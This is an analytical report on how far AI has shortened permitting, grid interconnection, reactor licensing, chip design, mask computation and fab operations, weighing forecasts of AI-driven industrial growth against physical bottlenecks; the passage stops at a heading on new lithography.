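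In the clearest test so far, in March 2026, the startup Everstar used its AI tool, Gordian, to turn a safety analysis written for the Department of Energy into sections of an NRC licence application. According to the Department of Energy (2026), the tool produced 208 pages in one day, which would typically take a team of people four to six weeks. It also listed information that an applicant would still have to supply. An expert who checked the document found it rigorous.

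But the safety analysis already existed, so the test only covered converting it into another format, not the engineering behind it. The analysis also described a generic reactor that no company was applying to build. The team still planned to check the document against NRC guidance, so the test can't show whether the regulator would accept it.

Microsoft claims a much larger saving, saying that Aalo Atomics, a reactor startup, reduced its permitting process by 92%. The figure probably refers to the company's own paperwork, because if it included the regulator's review, a two-year process would take two months. Microsoft sells the software, and its figure is weaker evidence than a comparison that names the document and the time a team would need.

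The NRC has accepted for review part of an application from Fermi America, which plans reactors for a data centre campus in Texas. World Nuclear News' *NRC accepts Fermi America's partial licence application* reports that the regulator expects no safety issues with the first two parts because they rely on a reactor design it has already licensed, a reason unrelated to AI. The regulator is also working with Fermi America on a pilot programme in which the applicant prepares the environmental impact documents. This could give AI drafting tools a larger role, since companies can adopt new software faster than a regulator can.

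If the design is finished and only the documents hold up submission, preparing the application six weeks faster would bring the licence forward by six weeks. More time could be saved in the regulator's own work, since the NRC's safety review of TerraPower's Wyoming reactor took 21 months. The Department of Energy cites a study that found AI could cut review cycles by as much as half. Halving TerraPower's review would have saved more than ten months.

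Idaho National Laboratory and Nvidia want to halve the time it takes to develop a reactor, according to Nuclear News' *INL teams with Nvidia in Prometheus project to accelerate nuclear deployment* (2026). This is only a target for now, and to meet it they would have to speed up manufacturing and construction as well as licensing.

### Checking grid applications

Before engineers can study a new power plant's effect on the grid, someone has to check the developer's application, which can run to 6,000 pages. PJM does part of this work with HyperQ, an AI tool from Tapestry, a project of Google's parent company Alphabet. HyperQ checks whether the developer has shown control of the land, supplied the right technical drawings and signed the forms properly. It flags errors for a person to review. According to an article Google sponsored in Latitude Media, HyperQ does in minutes what normally takes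 weeks.

PJM hasn't yet confirmed that HyperQ saves time. PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026) reports that it received 811 applications by April 27, 2026, and announced on August 3 that 715 projects had qualified for study. The screening therefore took up to 14 weeks even with HyperQ, though developers may have spent some of that time correcting their applications. PJM will evaluate the tool's effect during this round of studies, which it expects to finish in 2028.

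Eliminating those 14 weeks would shorten the time from application to agreement by at most about 15%, if PJM finishes at the start of 2028. That would be useful, but the studies take longer than 14 weeks.

### Running the grid studies

Engineers keep separate computer models of the same grid for different kinds of study. When they change one, they have to make the same change in all the others. Tapestry is building a single model for PJM to avoid this repeated work.

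Engineers at MISO, the Midwestern grid operator, took nearly two years to study a large group of projects by hand. SUGAR, software from Pearl Street Technologies, reproduced the study in 10 days with largely similar results, according to a letter from FERC commissioner David Rosner quoted by pv magazine (2025). SUGAR is closer to conventional engineering software than to a chatbot. It calculates how power would flow through the grid and which upgrades would fix any overloads.

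The software took 10 days to repeat a study that engineers had already finished, so it probably started with corrected data and a settled list of projects. Getting an agreement would probably take longer, because developers in a live study need time to fix their data and decide whether to accept the cost of upgrades. Some withdraw, and the engineers have to recalculate.

Fast calculation still helps with each of these problems. If a withdrawal triggers a new study that takes 10 days instead of several months, the remaining developers learn their new costs sooner and fewer may give up. Developers could also test several sites before applying, so they would have less reason to submit duplicate applications. Faster calculation is probably the most valuable saving from automation in permits, licences and grid studies, because an agreement often has to wait for the results.

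Other projects are at an earlier stage. ERCOT is working with MIT on machine learning for connection planning (Walton 2026, *Machine Learning Curves*). The Department of Energy is funding AI tools to speed up connection studies (Larson 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*). Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* reports that PJM and the utility Duke Energy have had success with AI in parts of the process.

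### Whether the queues have shortened

PJM has cleared its old backlog, mostly through changes other than AI. It began a reformed process in July 2023. By April 2025, when it announced its work with Google, only 67 of about 200 gigawatts were still waiting to be processed, according to PJM (2025). Stricter deposits and studying projects in groups accounted for much of that reduction, before HyperQ was introduced.

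PJM's proposed one-year review would halve the study period. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026) attributes the reduction to joint studies and to earlier requirements for money and proof of readiness. Automated tools may make the shorter schedule easier to meet, but the plan depends mainly on new rules, which FERC has yet to approve.

Faster studies won't deliver much power if projects stall after the studies are done. PJM has 51 gigawatts of projects with signed agreements, but developers are building many of them slowly or not at all because of state permits and equipment shortages. Canary Media's *PJM has finally greenlit a lot of new clean power* reports that utilities want several years even for simple grid upgrades and often finish them late. Nearly three years typically pass between agreement and operation. Developers could use that time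 better, for example by ordering transformers earlier, but only if the studies produce reliable results sooner.

### Cheap applications, cheap objections and errors

AI also makes applications easier to submit. If it halves the work of checking each one but twice as many arrive, the operator has as much work as before. The Texas grid queue swelled when companies could join it by filling out a form, which didn't require AI.

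Deposits and proof of site control protect a queue from a surge of AI-written requests better than difficult paperwork does, because an AI system can write a connection request for a few dollars but can't lower the deposit or supply the land. PJM required both for the 811 applications it received, and that number alone doesn't show whether AI encouraged any of them. The risk of a surge is greater where applying costs little beyond the writing.

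Objections are harder to limit, because a fee would shut out people with a legitimate interest. *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* (Raab, Nally and colleagues, 2025) mentions that members of the public now use generative AI to help write comments on environmental reviews, and that the number of comments is growing. It doesn't estimate how much of the growth comes from AI, so there is little evidence yet that AI has slowed any review.

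The effect would depend on how many different points people raise. If 10,000 people send versions of the same letter, software can sort them in about four hours and the agency can answer the shared points once. But if AI helps 500 people each raise a different technical objection, experts may have to investigate all 500. That would lengthen the review, but some of the objections could be right and might lead to a better project.

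Errors could add more delay than AI removes. Raab and colleagues warn that an agency risks lawsuits and a loss of public trust if its software misreads or ignores comments. OpenAI notes that when source documents are outdated or contradict each other, a model may not point this out unless told to. If AI shortens a review by 1.3 months, but a bad citation can lead a court to send the statement back for a year, the agency would lose time on average if AI raised the chance of that happening by more than about 11 percentage points. That is a large increase, so careful use should still save time, but a much smaller increase would cancel the savings if the court case takes several years.

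The table gives the usual duration of each step and the best evidence of what AI has saved.

| Step | Usual duration | Part AI can do | Saving shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental impact statement | 26 months (median in 2024) | Find past reviews, write first drafts | About 50% in research and up to 15% in drafting, by the estimates of testers and experts; none shown for the whole review |
| Sorting public comments | Varies with the number of comments | Group and summarise them | 94% of sorting time, in Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's own tests |
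| Field surveys, comment periods and lawsuits | Weeks to years | Help prepare and analyse documents | None shown |
| Converting a safety analysis into parts of a reactor application | 4–6 weeks | Write the draft and list missing information | Done in 1 day in one test, according to the Department of Energy |
| NRC safety review | 21 months for TerraPower | Search documents and check for gaps | None shown; one study suggests up to half |
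| Checking grid applications | Weeks | Read documents and flag errors | Minutes instead of weeks, according to Google's sponsored article; PJM is still evaluating |
| Grid study of a large group of projects | About 2 years at MISO | Calculate power flows and find upgrades | 10 days in a rerun of a finished study |
| Grid agreement to operation | 35 months (median for plants opened in 2024) | Help with permits, design and planning | None shown |

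## What AI has done for chip design, lithography and factory operation

Chip companies have used machine learning for more than a decade. They can test its results more directly than a permitting agency can, by simulating a circuit or counting the working chips on a wafer. AI can add compute by helping companies finish a chip, a machine or a fab sooner, get more working chips out of existing factories, or make each chip do more. Companies tend to call all of these "acceleration", though they affect the supply of compute in different ways.

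### AlphaChip and the layout of circuits

To design a chip, engineers describe in code what each circuit should do and check it in simulation. Software turns the code into logic gates, and the engineers then decide where each block goes on the silicon. The design phase ends with tape-out, when they send the finished design to the factory.

In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that they had used reinforcement learning to train a system, later named AlphaChip, to place the blocks. The system put blocks on an empty chip one at a time, received a score based on wire length and crowding, and tried again. According to the researchers, it took less than six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those that took engineers months.

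A group at UC San Diego led by Andrew Kahng tried to reproduce Google's method and reported in 2023 that older algorithms and commercial software usually did at least as well. Google's researchers replied that the group had skipped the step of training the system on earlier layouts and had used much less computing power. *Nature* added a warning note to Google's paper in 2023 and removed the note a year later.

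Outsiders still can't settle the dispute, because the best evidence comes from Google's chips, whose designs are secret. Google says AlphaChip placed 25 blocks of its 2024 TPU, using wires 6.2% shorter than in its engineers' layouts. Shorter wires save some power and let signals arrive sooner, so the chip was probably slightly better, but the figure doesn't show that Google finished it earlier.

### Design agents

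AI agents now work on much more of chip design than layout. Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, the main suppliers of chip-design software, all sell them. Downing (2026) notes in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* that the agents' work is still subject to checks by the companies' older tools. This is partly a strength, because those tools can catch an agent's mistakes before the chip is made. The products are very new. Downing (2026) reports in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* that Synopsys planned to make its seven specialised agents generally available by the end of 2026.

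The best evidence that AI can shorten chip design is Jalapeño, an inference chip that OpenAI developed with Broadcom. It went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. The usual cycle is 18 to 24 months, according to Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese overview of the field. OpenAI (2026) credits its own models, Broadcom's expertise and close cooperation between the hardware and software teams. SemiAnalysis agrees that AI sped up the work, but also credits OpenAI's heavy spending, pragmatic design choices and very strong team. Nobody has separated these causes, so AI's share of the 9 to 15 months saved is unknown.

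Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* points out that testing the silicon, raising the yield and building complete systems all come after tape-out. OpenAI had samples running in its lab by June 24, 2026. A wafer takes two to four months to make, so tape-out must have happened by about April, and design must have started by about July 2025. If OpenAI installs the first chips at the end of 2026, as it plans, the project will have taken at least 17 months. With a normal design cycle, it would have taken at least 26 months.

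In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its models had also optimised circuits that went into the Jalapeño chip, and that it was applying the same approach to AMD's hardware.

Some other results measure only the quality of the circuit. *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for an AI agent to design circuits. The agent either wrote the usual low-level circuit code directly, or wrote a more abstract program, let software translate it into circuit code, and then refined the result. Across 11 tasks, the second method produced circuits that ran 2.6 times as fast on average when tested on FPGAs, which are chips that users can rewire after manufacture. The comparison was between agents, so it doesn't show that either method beats human engineers.

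A startup had AI agents design a processor architecture, Frostbite, from scratch. In tests run before any chip was made, it delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of an in-order core, a simple kind of processor. The ratio fell to 3.83 on the 15 workloads that AI had not tuned, according to Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*. Frostbite is a general-purpose processor, so it would add little AI compute even if the manufactured chip performed as well.

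Faster design can put better chips on TSMC's wafers, though it doesn't increase the number of wafers. Performance per AI chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, if every new generation arrived nine months sooner, the same number of chips would provide about 1.4 times as much compute at any given date. This would be a one-time gain unless design kept getting faster. The gain would be smaller in practice, because part of the 1.6-fold growth comes from new manufacturing processes and from using more silicon per chip, which faster design can't speed up.

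A shorter cycle also helps companies predict what they will need, which Huxiu notes they have to do years ahead. A designer who starts nine months later knows more about the models the chip will run, though this benefit is harder to measure.

### Calculating the masks

Before a fab can make a new chip, someone has to calculate its masks, because a mask that simply copied the intended pattern would print a distorted version of it. Many of the shapes are smaller than the wavelength of the light, which spreads as it passes the mask, so a square corner prints round and the end of a line comes out short. An Nvidia executive told Data Center Dynamics that even a $300 million machine lacks the resolution to print the design without extra tricks.

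Computational lithography corrects for this in advance. Software predicts how a mask will print, compares the result with the intended pattern, shifts the edges of the shapes on the mask, and repeats until the two match. A more demanding version, inverse lithography, starts from the desired print and works out which mask would produce it, often one with curved shapes that an engineer would not have drawn.

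A full set of masks for one chip can take 30 million hours of processor time, according to eeNews Europe. Sharing the work, 40,000 processors would need about a month.

Nvidia's cuLitho software moves these calculations to AI chips, which can do many of them at once. Design & Reuse's *TSMC and Synopsys Bring Breakthrough NVIDIA Computational Lithography Platform to Production* reports that in tests with TSMC it ran 45 times faster for curved shapes and nearly 60 times faster for ordinary ones. By October 2024 TSMC was moving it into production. Most of this speed-up comes from better hardware and software for conventional physics calculations. AI adds to it by generating a nearly correct mask, which the conventional method then refines. Nvidia found that this doubled the speed again.

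The gain in production is far smaller. In June 2026 Nvidia (2026) put it at 20% to 50%, in either cost or cycle time, compared with ordinary processors at the same cost of ownership. The figures probably differ because a system built from AI chips costs far more than an ordinary server. TSMC could get a much larger speed-up by buying enough of these systems, but it would have to spend more.

If the whole 20% to 50% went into saving time, a month of mask calculation would shrink by 6 to 16 days. Customers would get the first wafers of a new chip up to two weeks sooner. The saving could be smaller, because a fab can start on the bottom layers before the masks for the upper ones are finished. Chips already in production wouldn't arrive faster. Engineers could also use the extra speed to calculate more elaborate masks, which print more reliably and so raise yield.

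ASML also sells mask-correction software and has used AI in it for more than ten years. It finished early validation of its first generative AI feature with a customer in January 2026, but ASML (2026) gives no figure for the time saved.

### Running the factory

TSMC uses AI in several parts of its fabs, though the published evidence contains few numbers.

Chip factories use AI to sort defects. Inspection machines photograph suspicious spots on a wafer, and image-recognition software classifies them as, for example, a particle, a scratch or a harmless speck. Engineers can then trace a cluster of similar defects to the machine that caused it. Nvidia reports that TSMC now detects defects better at the nanometre scale and has to label fewer images by hand when the manufacturing process changes. ASML uses AI to sharpen the images from its electron-beam inspection machines and to choose where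 they look, so the machines can check more wafers with the same accuracy. Better inspection raises yield, but neither Nvidia nor ASML says by how much.

TSMC also uses machine learning to find which of several hundred thousand process settings and readings account for differences between wafers. Nvidia calls the reduction in variation "significant" but gives no figure. With less variation, more chips work and more are fast enough to sell at the top grade.

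Virtual metrology, a related technique, estimates the film thickness or line width of wafers that a fab hasn't measured. Fabs measure only some wafers because each measurement takes time, but software can estimate the rest from the temperature, pressure and gas flow while the machine was working. Engineers can then adjust the machine before it spoils more wafers, which mostly helps yield. Predictive maintenance uses similar readings to spot a pump or valve that is about to fail, so that a crew can replace it between batches, which mostly helps uptime. Chipmakers were already using statistical versions of both in the 2000s, so today's output includes part of the benefit, and better AI can add only the rest.

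Scheduling work in a chip factory is difficult because each wafer returns to the same kinds of machine dozens of times, and thousands of wafers need those machines at once. TSMC now calculates schedules on Nvidia chips, which Nvidia says has led to "notable improvements" in productivity. These improvements increase wafer output only if the better schedules reduce idle time on the busiest machines.

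TSMC expects to get more wafers from its existing fabs. In the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its managers attributed this to "manufacturing excellence", which may include AI but certainly includes a lot of ordinary engineering.

### What a few points of yield or uptime are worth

More output from installed machines adds compute without waiting for a new building or a new EUV machine. That matters while ASML can't keep up with demand, as Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026) reports. The number of good dies a fab makes is

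good dies a year = wafers a year × dies per wafer × yield

A hypothetical fab processes 20,000 wafers a month, each with 65 large AI dies. Its yield is 60%, and its busiest machines run 90% of the time. In this example, AI raises the yield by three percentage points and the uptime of those machines by two.

| Change | Wafers a year | Yield | Good dies a year | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240,000 | 60% | 9.36 million | – |
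| Yield up 3 points | 240,000 | 63% | 9.83 million | 5.0% |
| Uptime up 2 points | 245,300 | 60% | 9.57 million | 2.2% |
| Both | 245,300 | 63% | 10.05 million | 7.3% |

To get the same 7.3% gain by building, the owner would have to add capacity for about 1,500 wafers a month, which could take years. By Patel's estimate of 55,000 logic wafers per gigawatt, the fab supplies about 4.4 gigawatts of AI chips a year, and the improvement adds about 0.3 gigawatts. At current rents, the added compute earns more than $3 billion a year.

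The extra dies are useful only if the other parts are available. They would need about 54,000 more memory wafers, so during a memory shortage many of them would sit in storage. A more reliable lithography machine would also not increase a fab's output if the etching machines were limiting it.

The same gain in yield raises output more when the starting yield is low. Three percentage points raise output by 15% in a new fab with a yield of 20%, but by only 3% in a mature one at 90%. AI that improves yield therefore helps most with large new chips made on new processes, and most AI chips are of this kind.

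These gains are useful but small compared with the growth in demand. New compute has been growing 2.5-fold a year, so a 7.3% increase equals about four weeks of growth. Even a perfect yield would be a one-time gain, raising this fab's output to only 1.67 times its original level, which equals less than seven months of growth.

### What ASML's work with Mistral has produced

In September 2025 ASML formed a partnership with Mistral AI, a French developer of language models, and invested €1.3 billion for a stake of about 11%. In ASML (2025), an interview about the company's results, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, gave two reasons for the deal: lithography machines depend more and more on software for their speed and precision, and AI could help ASML develop new products faster.

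According to Mistral AI's *ASML and Mistral* (2026), the first projects used AI to find software problems early, search machine logs for the causes of faults, and write technical documentation.

By June 2026, the clearest result had come from using AI to diagnose machine faults. In early pilots, AI identified certain errors more than 70% faster than before and matched engineers' accuracy. If an EUV machine is down 10% of the time, half of that downtime is unplanned, and engineers spend a quarter of the unplanned downtime finding the fault, then diagnosis takes up 1.25% of the machine's time. Cutting diagnosis time by 70% would let the machine process about 1% more wafers. Across the roughly 275 EUV machines in fabs, that would equal the output of nearly three extra machines, which would together cost about $1 billion. The real gain so far must be smaller, because the pilots covered only some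 parts of the machine and engineers still have to fetch and fit spare parts.

ASML has also used AI to tune the EUV light source, replacing some manual trial and error. In early tests at one customer, the tuning delivered more light to the wafer, which should let the machine expose more wafers an hour. It also speeds up the source's setup, which could slightly shorten the time between a machine's delivery and its first production wafers. ASML gives no figure for either gain.

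ASML's engineers have used AI to explore more than 12,000 designs in product development. The company doesn't say how many of these designs it adopted or how much development time this saved. Any benefit would appear mainly in future models, since better designs for those don't speed up the assembly of current machines.

Faster engineering at ASML would raise output of EUV machines only if its suppliers could provide more parts. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, from about 200 main suppliers and roughly 2,000 companies in the wider supply chain, according to TechSpot's *ASML says AI's effect on chipmaking will unfold*.

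### Whether AI has finished a fab or an EUV machine sooner

In January 2026, TSMC moved the opening of its second Arizona fab to an earlier date, citing strong customer demand, not AI. Five months later, Nvidia described how TSMC was using AI throughout its operations. ASML is also cutting the time it takes to build an EUV machine, but the savings it has described come from shorter testing and more free space on the factory floor.

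Digital twins, detailed computer models of a building and its machines, are the most direct attempt to shorten fab construction. Engineers can use them to find a pipe that blocks a machine's path, or to compare equipment layouts, before construction starts. TSMC is exploring a digital twin called FabTwin. Nvidia says it "vastly improves planning efficiency", but doesn't name any fab that opened sooner because of it.

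Exyte has used its own model, which it calls virtual commissioning, to plan a very large fab in Germany, and reports energy savings worth millions of dollars a year. The model can also simulate different construction schedules, but Exyte doesn't claim to have saved any time on that project. *TSMC to Elon Musk* (Nenni, 2026) sums up TSMC's message to Terafab, a newcomer, as "no shortcuts in building fabs".

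It is too early to expect much evidence either way. ASML's partnership with Mistral began little more than a year ago, and customers wait about that long for an EUV machine. A fab that TSMC planned with FabTwin from the start would probably not open before 2029.

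## Whether far more capable AI could shorten the physical steps

No company has yet said that AI helped it open a fab or deliver an EUV machine sooner. Forecasters disagree about how much artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever a human engineer can do at a computer, would shorten these lead times.

### A Samsung engineer's case for small gains

An engineer who builds AI models for a Samsung fab in the United States makes the sceptical case in a post, *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*. It assumes an AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed. Capacity for advanced chips is growing 14% a year, according to a projection by the industry association SEMI, and the engineer concludes that such an AI would raise this only to about 17% or 18%. The argument has five premises:

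1. Physical work holds fabs back more than office work does. AI could plan construction, analyse defects and train technicians much faster, but the physical steps would remain.
2. ASML makes only about 65 EUV machines a year. Each takes four to five months to assemble, or seven to nine including installation, and ASML's suppliers need time to expand.
3. Engineers can raise yield only by running wafers. A change in step 50 may cause defects in step 350, and some faults appear only at high volume, so no simulation covers everything. This work has historically taken one to two years for the most advanced processes.
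4. Some materials and tests take a fixed time. Concrete needs about a month to reach full strength, and new equipment must run for weeks or months before slow faults show up.
5. Construction has a fixed order and depends on the weather. Crews can't install machines in an unfinished building.

The engineer also cites Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* for the rule that lead times grow by about a year with each tenfold increase in compute.

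The growth figure doesn't follow from these premises. The engineer judged that growth would speed up by 20% to 30%, from 14% a year to between 16.8% and 18.2%. The post calls this uplift a guess based on experience and reading, and claims 70–80% confidence only for the analysis of bottlenecks. After three years, the world would have 8% to 11% more advanced capacity than without the speedup.

In places the post gives ASML's output as 65 EUV machines a quarter, four times the true figure. The error doesn't change the conclusion, because the engineer didn't use that figure to calculate the uplift. A bigger problem is that the 14% baseline looks low. On ASML's current plans, the number of EUV machines in use will grow by about 25% a year until 2029 without any help from AGI. Wafer capacity will grow more slowly because newer chips use more EUV layers, but probably still faster than 14% a year.

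Fixed steps such as a month of curing delay each fab, but the supply of machines limits how many can open in a year. The post's argument from fixed times is therefore much stronger for the next two or three years, when nearly all the fabs that could open are already under construction, than for the decade the post covers.

The engineer lists five things that would change the conclusion:

- a simulation that predicts yield without test wafers;
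- an increase in ASML's output from 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years;
- concrete that reaches full strength in hours;
- a new way of printing chips that makes EUV unnecessary;
- an earlier case in which automation removed the need for physical trial and error in a complex industry.

ASML's plan for 110 to 120 machines in 2028 would get it a third or so of the way from 65 to 200.

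### Forethought's three feedback loops

The research organisation Forethought expects much larger effects in the long run. Its paper *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops in which AI helps make better AI, or more of it.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main time lag | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% |
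| Chip technology | Research at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Months to bring new technology into fabs, then many months to make the chips | 65% |
| Chip production | All work in building and running fabs | Years to build new fabs | 80% |

These chances depend on whether doubling the effort put into a loop more than doubles its output. If it does, each doubling of AI's abilities leads to the next one in less time. In the past, each doubling of research spending on computer hardware produced roughly five doublings in computation per dollar. Forethought gives chip technology only a 65% chance because that spending paid for experiments as well as thinking, and because chips are getting closer to physical limits. For chip production, the reasoning is that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and fabs, so any improvement in the robots makes growth accelerate.

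The 80% figure therefore depends heavily on the assumption that robots can do every job in the supply chain. All three figures leave out regulation and conflict, and none indicates how soon the acceleration would come.

*Considerations on transformative AI and explosive growth* points out that the chip industry has used better hardware in its own work for decades without growing explosively. That is a reason for caution, but the industry relied on human engineers for its thinking, and better chips didn't increase their number. AGI could do the engineers' work, so better chips would then add to the supply of engineering labor.

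Chip designs can improve sooner than chipmaking machines, because a fab can often start making a new Nvidia design at once, while a better EUV machine has to be built and installed first. Forethought expects AI to speed up the quick parts first and then use what it learns to shorten the slow ones. In its fastest scenario, AI software becomes at least a million times more efficient within months, and the resulting technology greatly reduces the lags in chipmaking. Forethought's paper doesn't specify which fab steps would get shorter, or how.

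### A tenfold gain from better-directed workers

In a companion paper, Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, estimate how quickly physical production could grow once AI can do all the thinking. They call it a rough research note. At first, they suggest, AI would direct human workers through phones or other sensors, and physical output could rise about tenfold. They multiply three gains:

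- Average workers come close to the best ones (2×). Studies of mostly manual jobs suggest that the very best produce 1.5 to 2 times the average.
- Average firms come close to the best ones (3×). Firms far above the average produce 1.7 to 3.7 times as much.
- Office workers whose jobs AI has taken move into physical work (2×).

The product is 12, which they round down. The multiplication probably counts some gains twice, since good firms are good partly because they have good workers. Good firms may also have better machines or locations, which AI can't supply by giving instructions.

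*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a later series by Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates a much smaller gain from better-run plants. It attributes only about a third of the productivity gap between plants to things AI could replace, such as management and research. For a typical manufacturing plant, that means about 12% more output from the same labour, machines and materials, compared with the threefold gain that Davidson and Hadshar estimate.

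For a fab, 12% is the more realistic figure. Its busiest machines already run about 90% of the time, so it can't make ten times as many wafers however well AI directs its technicians. Better direction could do more for construction, where crews often wait for each other.

### Robots that double every year

Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double in about a year once robots can do the physical work, an estimate they reach in two ways. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

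One estimate starts from American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced about 48 cents of value for each dollar of physical capital it used. If all of that value were new factories and machines, the capital would double in about two years. Better management by AI could cut that doubling time by a factor of two to four, which more than makes up for the time needed to build complex factories.

The other estimate starts from the price of a robot. A humanoid that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year pays for itself in five months. Accounting for new factories for the robots raises this to between one and two years, and including savings on human thinking lowers it to about one year.

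Both methods assume that owners reinvest everything, and the factor of two to four is a judgement. The manufacturing average also covers factories that differ greatly. TSMC's first Arizona fab took more than three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production, so it could not have paid for a copy of itself in a year.

Binder's more careful calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses US government tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others and how much equipment it holds. In this calculation, the economy would double in about ten and a half months if robots and AI did all the work around the clock and all output went into growth.

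Construction time slows this growth. Lead times need not slow growth when somebody else pays for the new fabs in advance, but an economy that builds its machines only from its own output has to wait for each generation before it can build the next. Suppose each unit of capital produces r units of new capital a year, and new capital takes L years to start working. The growth rate g is then the solution of

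g = r × e^(−g × L)

With r = 1 and no lag, the economy doubles in about 8 months. With a two-year lag, it takes 20 months. If AI then makes capital ten times as productive but the lag stays the same, the doubling time falls to about 7.5 months, so growth speeds up 2.6-fold instead of tenfold. *The AI Industrial Explosion* also makes the point that greater efficiency helps much less once the lag is about as long as the doubling time.

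Even so, long lags don't stop growth in Binder's full model. In one case, the average wait before capital starts working is two years for structures and six months for equipment, and the economy still doubles in about 18 months. Because builders put in capital gradually, an average wait of two years corresponds to a project lasting about four, roughly as long as TSMC's first Arizona fab took.

This result is hard to apply to chips because no industry in the tables is as narrow as EUV mirrors, and because the model assumes that every input can grow along with the rest. The economists Jones and Tonetti model an economy of "weak links", in which even unlimited output of some tasks leaves total output finite. If mirror production grew by 30% a year while production of every other input doubled, chip production would grow only as fast as mirror production until someone found a way around that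 limit.

Expansion would also take time because today's economy makes too few machine tools and other capital goods. *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that energy production, its best measure of overall size, would take about four years to double and roughly two more to double again. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, likewise expects the first doubling of total production to take several years. So even if AGI arrived in 2028, most of the extra fabs would come after 2031.

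Binder assumes full automation and asks what would follow. According to a note introducing a repost of Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), the analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

### One fab under three assumptions

These views can be tested against the schedule of TSMC's first Arizona fab, which took about 54 months from announcement to volume production. For illustration, the table divides the 23 months after the first machines arrived into 8 for installing and checking machines and 15 for five rounds of test wafers. When Amdahl's formula is extended to several steps, the total time is the sum of each step's time divided by its own speed-up.

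| Months | Actual schedule | AI speeds design and permits | AI also directs construction and ramp | AI removes steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and permits | 11 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Building and cleanroom | 20 | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Installing and checking machines | 8 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Test wafers | 15 | 15 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| **Total** | **54** | **44.1** | **22.6** | **9.6** |
| Speed-up | – | 1.2× | 2.4× | 5.6× |
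| Total if EUV machines arrive 15 months after the decision | 54 | 44.1 | 26.5 | 19.5 |

If AI makes only design and permitting ten times faster, the fab opens 10 months sooner. That estimate is generous, because preparing documents faster doesn't shorten public comment periods. Even if design and permitting were instant, the fab would still take 43 months to open.

If AI also directs the physical work, it could schedule crews better, keep them working around the clock and choose more informative tests. The table assumes that this halves the time each physical stage takes. Halving construction time seems possible, given how far crash programmes have cut build times and how much faster Taiwan builds. Halving the test rounds is less certain. AI could do this by learning more from each wafer, but some defects appear only after engineers have fixed others.

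In the last case, the steps themselves change. Crews assemble the fab from standard modules that arrive with pipes and wiring installed. Machine makers test groups of tools together before shipping them. Simulation replaces all but one round of test wafers. The numbers for this case are illustrative, since nobody has built an advanced fab this way.

The bottom row shows why the formula alone is too optimistic. The engineer puts the lead time for an EUV machine at 12 to 18 months. In the actual schedule, the fab needed its first machines 31 months after the announcement, so TSMC had time to order them. A fab that was ready for machines after 5 months would have to wait another 10 months for them. One buyer could avoid this wait by ordering machines before choosing a site, but the industry as a whole can avoid it only if ASML makes more machines.

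Most of the disagreement is about the last case. The engineer already accepts that AI would speed up office work, construction planning and defect analysis. Davidson and Hadshar's AI-directed workers belong to the middle case. In Binder's estimate, permits take no time and most physical steps take about a third as long, which would reduce the time for this fab to about 14 months. But Binder also lists yield curves and concrete setting as limits AI can't remove with present technology.

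AI would have to make some steps unnecessary to get much below that. The engineer would change position if they saw this happen, and Forethought's fastest scenario seems to depend on it. Past results don't settle whether it could happen. Better planning has often shortened construction, but chipmakers have never introduced an advanced process without many rounds of test wafers.

### Robots

The engineer thinks humanoid robots would raise a working fab's output by less than 1%. Machines already do nearly everything in an advanced fab except maintenance and repair. Robots would need at least months of testing before taking on that work, because fitting the wrong seal could ruin a lot of production. Schools can also train human technicians in eight weeks to two years.

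This is convincing for a fab that is already running, but robots could matter more in building one, where skilled installers have been scarce. If robots were as productive as people and each worked 8,000 hours a year, about 5,250 of them could do the 35 million hours of construction work for a large fab in ten months. At $30,000 each, they would cost about $160 million, less than 1% of the fab's price. The Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, Binder reports, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one.

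The price and number of robots are therefore unlikely to be the main obstacles. *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites an Epoch AI estimate that companies could make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand suddenly surged. It is much less clear when a robot could weld ultra-clean pipe or align a machine as reliably as a skilled worker. If such a robot existed at the start of 2028, robot makers might need 18 months to build factories for it, and construction firms might need another six months to test it. A fab that then took 22.6 months to build would open in late 2031.

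Robots might help least with work that requires the rarest skills. Forethought notes that chip researchers often pass specialised knowledge from master to apprentice, which leaves little data for training AI. The same is probably true of the people who polish EUV mirrors. A robot that learned their craft could run more polishing machines, but it would still have to measure each mirror between rounds of polishing.

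### New kinds of lithography

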